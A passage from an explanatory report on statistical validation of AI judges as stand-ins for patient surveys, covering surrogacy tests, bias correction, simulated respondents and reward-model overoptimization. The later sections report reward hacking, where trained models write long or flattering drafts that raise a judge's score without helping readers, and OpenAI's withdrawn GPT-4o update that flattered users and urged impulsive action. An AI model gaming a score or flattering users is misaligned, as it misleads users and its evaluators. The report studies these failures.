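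They recommend using the test only if people agree with each other at an alpha of at least 0.2. Below about 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, because the margin grows as people disagree more. The test also can't detect errors that people and the model share, such as both missing a false statement in a confident explanation.

A judge that always predicts the majority verdict will do very well on either test but can still get the survey result wrong. Suppose that for 75% of test results, four in five patients prefer A, and for the other 25%, four in five prefer B. A's true win rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen patient 80% of the time, while two patients agree with each other 68% of the time (an alpha of about 0.30). But it gives A a win rate of 75%, which is 10 points too high.

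Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version for studies that need to preserve differences of opinion. It would reject this judge because the judge raises agreement too much. The developer should also test the survey result directly by checking whether the 90% interval for the difference between the judge's and the patients' win rates lies within 5 points of zero.

### Subgroups, close cases and new versions

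A substitute that passes on average can still fail for one group. When Omar and colleagues applied their test to DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with annotators from all backgrounds pooled, but three of them failed among Latinx annotators. The developer should choose the important groups in advance, such as patients over 65, and recruit enough people from each to run the test separately.

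Close cases need their own analysis because a judge may detect differences where people don't. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published studies with language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. A validation study that includes only obviously good and bad explanations wouldn't reveal this problem. The developer should include revisions that patients can barely tell apart, and check that the judge doesn't show strong preferences among them.

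The final test should use versions that the developer did not use to choose the judge or write its prompt. A prompt that the developer has adjusted until the judge agrees with patients on versions A and B may do worse on version C. Ideally, the new versions should come from the model and writing style that the hospital will use next.

The developer should also analyse each kind of change separately, because combining them can make a judge look more useful than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, one kind of change lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while another kind raises both by 3 points. Within each kind, changes in the score and the outcome are unrelated. The squared correlation across all the changes is 0.81, but only because the two kinds have different averages. If rewording a prompt and switching to a new model differed in this way, the judge would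 not help the developer choose between two rewordings. Validating a judge by ranking very different systems carries the same risk.

### How noise hides a real relationship

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, the developer needs a record of how much each past revision changed the judge's score and patients' average answer. Sampling error in both changes makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation.

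The size of the effect depends on reliability, which here is the share of the variation in the measured changes that comes from real differences between revisions. In Schultzberg's running example, the real changes in the score have a variance of 4 and sampling error adds 1, so the reliability is 4 / 5, or 0.8. The real changes in the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and sampling error adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the observed one will be about

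0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A developer who saw 0.24 might wrongly reject a useful judge. Subtracting the known sampling error from the observed variances recovers the 0.6 on average, but a single corrected estimate can still be far from the true value. In simulations with 200 revisions, a true value of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13. The corrected estimate averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17.

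The record also has to include revisions that looked bad. If the developer surveys patients only about revisions that passed an earlier check, the correction can subtract more noise than the remaining data contain. In one such case, Schultzberg's method gave a squared correlation of 1 when the true value was 0.6.

Even a squared correlation of 0.6 can leave most changes needing a live test. Schultzberg derives a rule that releases a change if it has at most a 10% chance of failing to improve the outcome, drops it if it has at most a 10% chance of improving the outcome, and otherwise sends it to a live test. In the running example, the rule releases changes that raise the score by at least 2.9 points (14% of changes), drops those that lower it by at least 3.0 points (6%), and sends the remaining 80% to a live test. With a squared correlation of 0.9, the rule settles 43% of changes without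 a live test.

The rule also has to be estimated from many past changes. Schultzberg set the limit at 5% and estimated the rule from simulated past changes. The true error rate among released changes exceeded the limit in 20% of simulations with 100 past changes and in 6% with 400. A hospital with a dozen tested revisions can't establish trial-level surrogacy to this standard. It can still use the judge to discard poor drafts if it surveys patients before releasing the rest.

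### 183 headline changes

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a news website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. GPT-4o mini scored every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

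The squared correlation between scores and clicks was only 0.023, even after correction for attenuation. Attenuation was not the main problem, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the scores and 0.74 for the clicks. At a 10% risk limit, the rule would have released a headline only if its score rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to a live test. Results for ten kinds of headline change were no more conclusive, because each kind had between 9 and 27 examples.

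This result is about clicks, so it doesn't show that AI judges fail to predict survey answers. The judge scored how informative each headline was, which can work against clicks because a headline that gives away the point leaves less reason to read the article. The judge might have done much better if Upworthy had asked readers to rate informativeness. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately. The analysis shows that precise scores can be nearly useless for a particular decision, and that the rule sends changes to people when that happens.

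Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, also used the Upworthy data, but substituted language-model outputs for readers' responses. The raw outputs recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people, and adjusting them with human data closed the gap. Persson and colleagues stress that past data can support such an adjustment, but that confirming it works for a new change still requires answers from people.

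### Audits after release

A judge that passes every test can become unreliable later. The hospital might start sending more complicated results, or the developer might learn to write text that scores well without being clearer. If the developer surveys patients only about revisions on which the judge is undecided, nobody will notice if the revisions the judge approves stop helping.

Schultzberg's remedy is to audit a random sample of the approved revisions. For each audited revision, the developer would keep sending the old explanation to a random group of patients, send the revised explanation to the rest, and survey both groups.

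In a simulation of this problem, large gains in the score suddenly stopped leading to better outcomes. Without audits, 31% of released changes failed to improve the outcome, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the released changes detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds of releases after it began.

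Each round in the simulation had 150 candidate changes, about 19 of which were released without a test. A developer who revises an explanation every few weeks and collects audits at the same rate would have only a handful a year, so surveying patients about every revision the judge approves makes more sense.

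## Correcting comparisons with a small survey

Surveying patients about every revision takes a lot of patients, but the AI judge can reduce the number needed. The developer can run the judge on thousands of texts, survey patients about a few hundred of them, and use those responses to measure and correct the judge's error. This doesn't require trial-level surrogacy, because patients assess some texts from every new version. The corrected result will be right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

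### The basic estimator

Suppose the judge compares versions A and B for 10,000 test results, and A wins 75% of the time. For each of another 400 results, drawn at random from the same population, both the judge and a randomly chosen patient make the comparison. The judge picks A for 74% of these 400 results, and the patients pick A for 64%. The judge's win rate for A is therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected win rate is 75 − 10 = 65%.

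Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the general formula. If f is the judge's prediction and Y is the person's answer, then

estimate = average of f over the N predicted cases + average of (Y − f) over the n surveyed cases

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, though for a simple average it follows an older method from survey statistics, the difference estimator.

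The gain comes from correcting for chance differences between the surveyed results and the rest. The patients' answers alone put A at 64%. The judge gave A 74% on the surveyed results and 75% on the others, which suggests that the surveyed results happened to be slightly less favourable to A than the rest, so the correction raises the patients' figure slightly.

The substitute doesn't have to use the survey's scale. If the surveyed patients rate version A from 1 to 5, the formula gives an average rating even when f comes from comparisons or a text metric. The formula can therefore recover levels that comparisons alone can't.

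The formula needs both sets of texts to represent the same population, and the surveyed patients to represent the patients the developer cares about. As in a validation study, the developer shouldn't tune the judge's prompt on the 400 answers. If there are no other answers to tune on, the developer can tune on half of the survey and correct with the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

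### How many survey answers it saves

The gain depends on how well the judge's predictions track individual answers. Let R² be the squared correlation between the two. If the developer first rescales the predictions to fit the survey answers as well as possible, the corrected estimate is as precise as a survey of

1 / (R² / N + (1 − R²) / n)

people. With 400 surveyed cases, 10,000 predicted cases and a correlation of 0.7, R² is 0.49 and the result is about 755. The last column shows the limit if the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited, which is n / (1 − R²).

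| Correlation | R² | Worth of 400 answers with 10,000 predictions | Worth with unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 755 | 784 |
| 0.54 | 0.30 | 559 | 569 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 438 | 440 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 416 | 417 |

For a given precision, the largest possible saving in survey answers is R². A judge with a correlation of 0.7 can save at most 49% of the answers, and one with a correlation of 0.3 can save at most 9%.

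If the raw predictions vary as much as patients' answers do, a correlation of 0.7 makes 400 answers as precise as 625, compared with 755 if the predictions are rescaled. At a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate is only as precise as 278 answers, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. To rescale the predictions, the developer can estimate a weight from the surveyed cases and multiply f by it in both parts of the formula. The weight shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

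Disagreement between patients also limits how many survey answers a judge can replace, however good the judge is. In the earlier case, four in five patients prefer A for 75% of test results, and four in five prefer B for the rest. A judge that always picks the majority's choice predicts as well as the texts allow, but its verdicts have a correlation of only 0.54 with a single patient's choice. The best weight is 0.6, because patients are 60 percentage points more likely to choose A when the judge does. With this correction, the 400 answers give as precise an estimate as 559 uncorrected answers would, which narrows the survey's margin of error from about 4.7 percentage points to 4.0.

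The limiting R² in this example is 0.30 because that is the patients' alpha, their agreement with each other beyond chance. R² can't exceed alpha when each patient compares one pair and the judge is given only the texts. The developer can therefore estimate the largest possible saving before building a judge by having two patients compare each of a few hundred pairs.

Wei and Zhu measured the gains on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, one mostly about opinions and the other about health. They predicted each answer from the kind of background information a census collects. Models trained on survey data made the averages as precise as those from a survey 7–12% larger, so 400 answers would be worth about 428 to 448. Language models gave smaller gains. A judge that reads the texts has different information, so the developer's gain could be larger, but these figures are a useful check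 on expectations.

The developer doesn't need 10,000 verdicts either. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of judged texts per surveyed patient is √[R² / (1 − R²) × (cost of a patient's answer / cost of a verdict)]. If an answer costs $2, a verdict costs half a cent and R² is 0.30, that is about 13 texts per patient, or 5,200 for 400 patients.

### What the correction can't fix

The correction assumes the survey is unbiased. If patients who found version A confusing are less likely to reply, the estimate keeps that bias, and its narrower margin of error makes the wrong answer look more certain. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated surveys in which people's answers affected whether they replied. Their method combined AI predictions with a model of who responds, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the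 time. The bias was small when replying depended only on traits the researchers could observe. Correction therefore doesn't replace following up with the patients who didn't reply.

A correction that is right for the population can also be wrong for every group in it. Suppose half the patients are over 65, and the judge estimates that 75% of each age group prefers A. In fact, 75% of younger patients and 55% of older patients prefer A, so the overall correction is −10 points. Applying it to each group gives 65% for both, which is still 10 points too high for older patients and is now 10 points too low for younger patients, for whom the judge had been right. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 study by Krsteski and colleagues in which a population-level correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. Correcting a subgroup's result therefore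 requires surveying enough people in that subgroup to estimate its own correction.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating how often the judge passes good and bad outputs and using those rates to correct the result. In its simplest form, if a judge passes 90% of clear explanations and 5% of unclear ones, and passes 60% overall, the true share of clear explanations is (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 65%. This works only if the rates hold for the new texts too, and in Schultzberg's example they changed with the writing style, so last month's correction may be wrong for a new version.

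### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking whether a correction still holds each time the system changes. They first fit a curve that translates the judge's score into the expected value of a more expensive label. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises, and its average matches the average label. An optional step before the fit accounts for the answer's length, so that an 8 for a long answer can mean something different from an 8 for a short one. This would be useful to the developer, whose versions differ so much in length.

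The evaluator then audits the calibration on each new system by collecting a small sample of expensive labels and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator either recalibrates or makes no claim about that system's level.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using answers from five systems, including a near copy of the base system and one designed to be unhelpful. In 50 repetitions, confidence intervals computed from the uncorrected judge scores never contained the true value. The same would happen in the developer's example, where the interval from 10,000 verdicts extends less than one point either side of the judge's 75%. It will miss the patients' 65% every time, and collecting more verdicts would only narrow it.

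After correction, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as they should. They were wider because they included the uncertainty in the calibration curve. With labels for 5% of the prompts, that uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance.

The calibration from the base system passed the audit on three of the other systems and failed on the unhelpful one, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The audit can clearly detect an error that large, but smaller errors are harder to catch. If the differences between patients' ratings and the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting an average error of 0.2 points with 80% power requires about 200 patients, and detecting 0.1 requires nearly 800. When two versions are close, an adequate audit requires almost as many patients as surveying the new version directly.

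The method also ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time with 5% of the labels, and 94% on average across all settings. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system, which ought to be easy to place. Landesberg and Narayan put the cost at a fourteenth of labelling everything, with each label costing 16 times as much as a judge score. That matches buying labels for the base system only:

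(5 × 16) / (5 + 0.05 × 16) = 13.8

Auditing the other four systems with equally large samples would reduce the saving to about ninefold.

The biggest limitation is that the expensive labels, which the paper calls the "oracle", came from GPT-5, not people. The results show that a cheap model's scores can stand in for an expensive model's after calibration. But two language models may well share preferences that patients don't have, and GPT-5 is probably more consistent than a population of patients who each answer once. Someone still has to repeat the test with a random sample of people and check the coverage, the saving and whether the audit detects smaller failures.

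Landesberg and Narayan also tried to estimate how good a new system was without generating new texts, by reweighting the base system's old answers towards those the new system would be likely to give. This ranked pairs correctly only 38–47% of the time, no better than guessing, because the base system had rarely produced anything like the new system's answers. Generating new texts is cheap, so the developer should do that instead.

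### Ranking several versions

A developer comparing several versions of a model needs a corrected win rate for each and a measure of how certain their order is. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calculating both. Each model's win rate is its chance of beating another model picked at random. The method estimates these rates from many comparisons judged by an AI, corrects them with a small set also judged by people, and calculates the joint uncertainty of all the rates.

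It then gives each model a range of possible positions, called a rank-set. One model counts as better than another only if it is ahead in every plausible combination of win rates. If models A and B both clearly beat C but can't be separated from each other, A and B each get positions 1 to 2 and C gets position 3. With enough data, the ranges contain all the true positions at the chosen confidence level, say 95%, however poorly the judge agrees with people.

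The test used Chatbot Arena votes on 12 models, with rankings from 6,336 human votes as the baseline. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely position differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Correcting the verdicts with 990 human votes, or 15 for each pair of models, reduced the number of models that differed to 3. The uncorrected ranges for the models' positions were narrower than the corrected ones, so they looked more certain and were wrong more often.

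Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 human votes gave a better balance between narrow ranges and agreement with the baseline than using the votes alone. GPT-3.5's verdicts were less useful. All three judges are now old, and current ones may help more. However, the correction makes the ranking match Arena's self-selected voters, so the developer would need comparisons from sampled patients instead.

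### AI-simulated respondents

A language model can also answer the survey as if it were a particular person. The researcher gives the model a profile, such as "woman, 58, manager, university degree", and records its answer. Researchers call these simulated people synthetic respondents or silicon samples, or digital twins if each one imitates a real person. Polling firms are interested partly because so few people reply to them. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that only 0.5–2% of Americans will complete an interview when called or texted.

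In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT to adopt different personas and rate how warmly each would feel towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a major American election survey, but they varied less than people's ratings, and the relationships between variables often differed from those in the survey.

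Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran a much stricter test on 37 models. They used a Lithuanian survey of 263 employees, with 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model received 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees and filled in the questionnaire for them. A score from 0 to 1 combined five measures of how well the models' answers matched the human ones, including the spread of answers and the correlations between questions.

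| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 |
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.89 |

The 0.89 is the score of the 100 people's original answers compared with the full sample, so a perfect simulation of them would reach it. Nobody answered the survey twice. The statistical model does not use language and only generates answers with the right frequencies and correlations. A researcher who has already surveyed 163 people can therefore do as well without a language model. But the statistical model was fitted to real answers to the same questions, and the language models were given none, so 0.81 is fairly impressive for someone with no survey data.

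The score also doesn't reflect serious faults. Each simulated person's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 on average, compared with 1.19 for real people. This fits the earlier finding that simulated patients never chose the most difficult ratings for a long document. The models also produced statistically significant results on four of seven causal pathways for which the human data showed none. Simulating more people didn't close the gap with the statistical model.

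Pew Research Center, which runs large surveys of the American public, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Pew's work depends on interviewing people, and Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that Pew doesn't model public opinion with AI, but other researchers have found the same problem.

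In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four language models on an American survey and one covering 63 countries. None predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple model based on demographics. The language models also inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

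The Lithuanian audit seems to contradict this. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a profile from employee to manager or back, the models' answers moved by about as much as real managers and employees differ. The models may exaggerate differences in politics and nationality more than differences in job role. The developer can't assume that a model won't exaggerate age differences, since it could easily caricature older patients as wanting everything short and simple.

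Consistent simulated answers don't necessarily match human answers either. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with 21 synthetic datasets and three human samples. According to the summary in CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break's *Consistently Wrong* (2026), the simulations became good at reproducing their own answers, but not as good at reproducing people's.

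### The best results for simulation

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a test in which the model could not have memorised the answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each from a real person's profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions as these simulated residents, and the researchers registered the predictions before anyone had put those questions to real residents.

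The predicted and actual averages for the 22 questions had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical predictions. For differences between city and county residents, the rank correlation was 0.88, as high as the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The simulation was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people. It also failed to predict differences between conservatives and liberals (0.08), although real residents' views hardly differed by ideology on these mostly local questions.

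Although the model's ranking was good, some of its predictions for individual answers were far off. It predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but the true figure was 37.5%. Bafna and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to choose which questions to ask, and real respondents to produce the estimates. Gallup, another polling organisation, also sees potential in using simulated answers to pre-test questions. The developer could use simulated patients to find a clarity question that nearly everyone would answer with a 5, and drop it before the survey.

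Other studies have had encouraging results in experiments and market research. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), GPT-5.2 simulated 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines. People trusted headlines favouring their own side more than those favouring the other, and GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap. Of two smaller models, one reproduced 36% of the gap and the other reproduced none. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 study by Maier and colleagues in which GPT-4o's simulated purchase intentions achieved about 90% of the attainable correlation with people's answers across 57 consumer surveys, though the model didn't consistently reproduce patterns by gender, region and ethnicity.

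Simulations built from long interviews have done better still. Bafna and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, these simulations predicted people's survey answers almost as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But Tigre and Souto report a correlation of only 0.20 between real people and digital twins built from 500 or more of their earlier answers. Different measures may explain part of the difference, because a simulation can be accurate on questions that most people answer alike without capturing how individuals differ.

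If the developer used twins like those to predict survey answers, a correlation of 0.20 would make 400 real answers as informative as 417 at most. But an AI judge sees only the explanations, while a simulated patient also uses information about the reader. Disagreement between patients limits how many real answers the judge can save, and adding the simulation could take the saving past that limit. Wei and Zhu's results suggest that basic background facts alone wouldn't increase the saving much.

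## Training a model on the substitute

Once the developer can correct the AI judge's verdicts, it may use the judge to improve the explanations. One way is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant writes n drafts for each test result and the hospital sends the highest-scoring one. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the judge or a reward model scores the assistant's drafts and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely.

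Both methods search for high scores, and a draft can score high either because patients would find it clear or because the judge overrates it. With a fixed set of texts, researchers can use a small survey to measure the judge's average error and subtract it. But training changes the texts and favours those the judge overrates. If training goes far enough, it leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while patients' answers stop improving or get worse.

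### Choosing the best of 64 drafts

Suppose the assistant writes 64 drafts explaining one kidney test, and the draft the judge scores highest is chosen. If the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If the drafts' average ratings from patients are linearly related to the judge's scores, with a correlation of 0.7, the expected gain in patients' ratings is 0.7 × 2.3, or about 1.6 standard deviations. If the drafts' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, patients will rate the chosen draft about half a point clearer than a typical one.

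The missing 0.7 standard deviations are the judge's errors, since the winning draft won partly because the judge overrated it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting more strongly on it always raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score.

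The correlation of 0.7 has to hold among drafts for the same test result, where it can be much lower than across all texts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were poor, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have given. At a correlation of 0.27, the best-of-64 gain would be 0.6 standard deviations, instead of 1.6 at 0.7.

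GPT-5 also gave only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. When it compared answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. But Landesberg found that comparing helped less reliably when there were four answers to choose from. The reference scores came with the dataset, so these results don't test GPT-5 against a survey.

### When a flaw raises the score

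The assumption most likely to fail is that the relationship is a straight line. Only about 1% of drafts score as high as the typical best of 64, so a validation study of 400 random drafts would include about four of them, leaving the developer with little evidence about the kind of text that selection will pick.

Suppose 2% of drafts are a full page long. The judge scores length as thoroughness and rates these drafts 5 standard deviations higher, while patients rate them 2 standard deviations lower. Among drafts of the same type, the judge's scores and patients' ratings still have a correlation of 0.7. The table shows the average results, in standard deviations from an average draft.

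| Drafts to choose from | Chance that at least one fills a page | Judge's score for the chosen draft | Patients' rating of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| 16 | 28% | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| 64 | 73% | +4.4 | −0.8 |

With 64 drafts, the hospital would do better to pick one at random. Yet across all drafts the judge's scores still correlate at about 0.4 with patients' ratings, so an ordinary validation study would find the judge moderately useful.

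Reinforcement learning can make such drafts common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which a flawed text that a model writes 2% of the time gets the highest score. In the standard idealised account, training multiplies each text's probability by exp(score / λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. With λ = 1, training would raise the share of page-long drafts in the developer's example from 2% to 75%.

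The same could happen with flattery instead of length, since the user studies described earlier found that people often rate flattering answers higher. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some errors are harmless. For example, a judge that adds the same amount to every score still picks the right draft. Errors do harm when they favour a kind of text that the model can learn to write. In one case the paper cites, changing a prompt raised the measured match between a model's reasons and reference reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the reference vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

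### Experiments on overoptimization

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Surveying people at every stage would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played their part and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

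gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected texts' distribution has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so at n = 64 it is 3.2 and d is 1.8. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

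Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Simple noise can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to texts unlike any the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers no longer help. They had seen models trained this way write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

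Newer experiments confirm the general problem with current models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-64, the K part of the limit is 2.5σ, slightly above the 2.3σ that a perfect judge would achieve. The other part grows extremely slowly. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

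Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score closely followed √(ln M) (R² = 0.992), although ln M fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well (0.990). Under either formula, a developer who wants to optimise much harder will need far more comparisons to do so safely.

Reward models can give their highest scores where those scores are least reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three reward models by having each pick its highest-scoring answer from 405 candidates per prompt. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest.

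*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also leads to overoptimization, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse. Developers still use length corrections. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, includes a penalty that grows with length, but a penalty can at best remove a flaw that the developer already knows about.

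All these experiments used AI models as the standard, so the developer can't use the point of decline in them to predict when patients' ratings would start to fall.

### Whether an accurate reward model trains a good model

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. This works fairly well for best-of-n. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' scores on the paper's accuracy test correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

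For reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy predicted results much less reliably. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. The least accurate reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test gave similarly good ones. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

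Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between the scores of a model's own answers. If a reward model ranks the answers perfectly but scores them almost equally, the model learns slowly, although best-of-n would still pick the right answer. They built such a reward model by moving their gold model's scores closer together without changing the order. Training with it improved the gold score more slowly than training with reward models that made many mistakes. The advantage of the less accurate reward models may not last, because with enough training their gold score levels off sooner and can fall.

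Accuracy also depends on whose answers the reward model ranks. In the same study, a reward model trained on a standard dataset correctly ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs but only 59% of pairs written by the language model being trained. A reward model trained on the language model's answers scored 63% on the dataset's pairs and 66% on the language model's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the standard dataset but low accuracy on the language model's answers trained it poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. The developer should therefore test a reward model on answers from the language model it will be used to train.

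An AI judge's accuracy on tests may not be enough to predict how well it will train a model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. The judge's reward rose steadily both times. The model improved on tests of science, coding, following instructions and general ability when trained with one judge, but its performance collapsed when trained with the other.

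The judge behind the collapse more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one test, 59% of its correct verdicts had bad reasons, compared with 40% of the other judge's. Two judges are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were bad. But the explanation fits the developer's problem, because a judge that prefers the clearer draft for its length will be right until the assistant learns to write longer drafts that are no clearer.

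A reward model that does well in a best-of-n trial may still not work for training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of them quickly led to worse answers when used in reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

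| Evidence | Kind of evidence | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down, newly added as a training reward | Feedback on single responses | The change looked beneficial when tested on its own |
| Thumbs up and down in tests with a small group of users | Feedback on single responses | Users seemed to like the model |
| Side-by-side preferences in the same tests | Comparisons | Part of the same favourable result |
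| Usage patterns in the same tests | Behaviour | Part of the same favourable result |
| Automatic evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Impressions from using the model | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the GPT‑4o update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

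The new reward came from feedback on single responses, so the episode isn't evidence that training on comparisons caused the flattery. OpenAI also suspected that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish separate results for the side-by-side preferences, so outsiders can't tell whether they looked better or worse than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

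The more general problem was that OpenAI rewarded the model for users' immediate approval and then relied heavily on the same signal to test it. Bansal and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which evaluating models with one feedback format can favour those trained on that format. A survey asking users a few weeks later whether ChatGPT's advice had served them well might have revealed the flattery, but only if OpenAI had run it before the full release.

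### Comparisons, ratings, both, or survey answers

The choice of training data determines what a model learns to predict.

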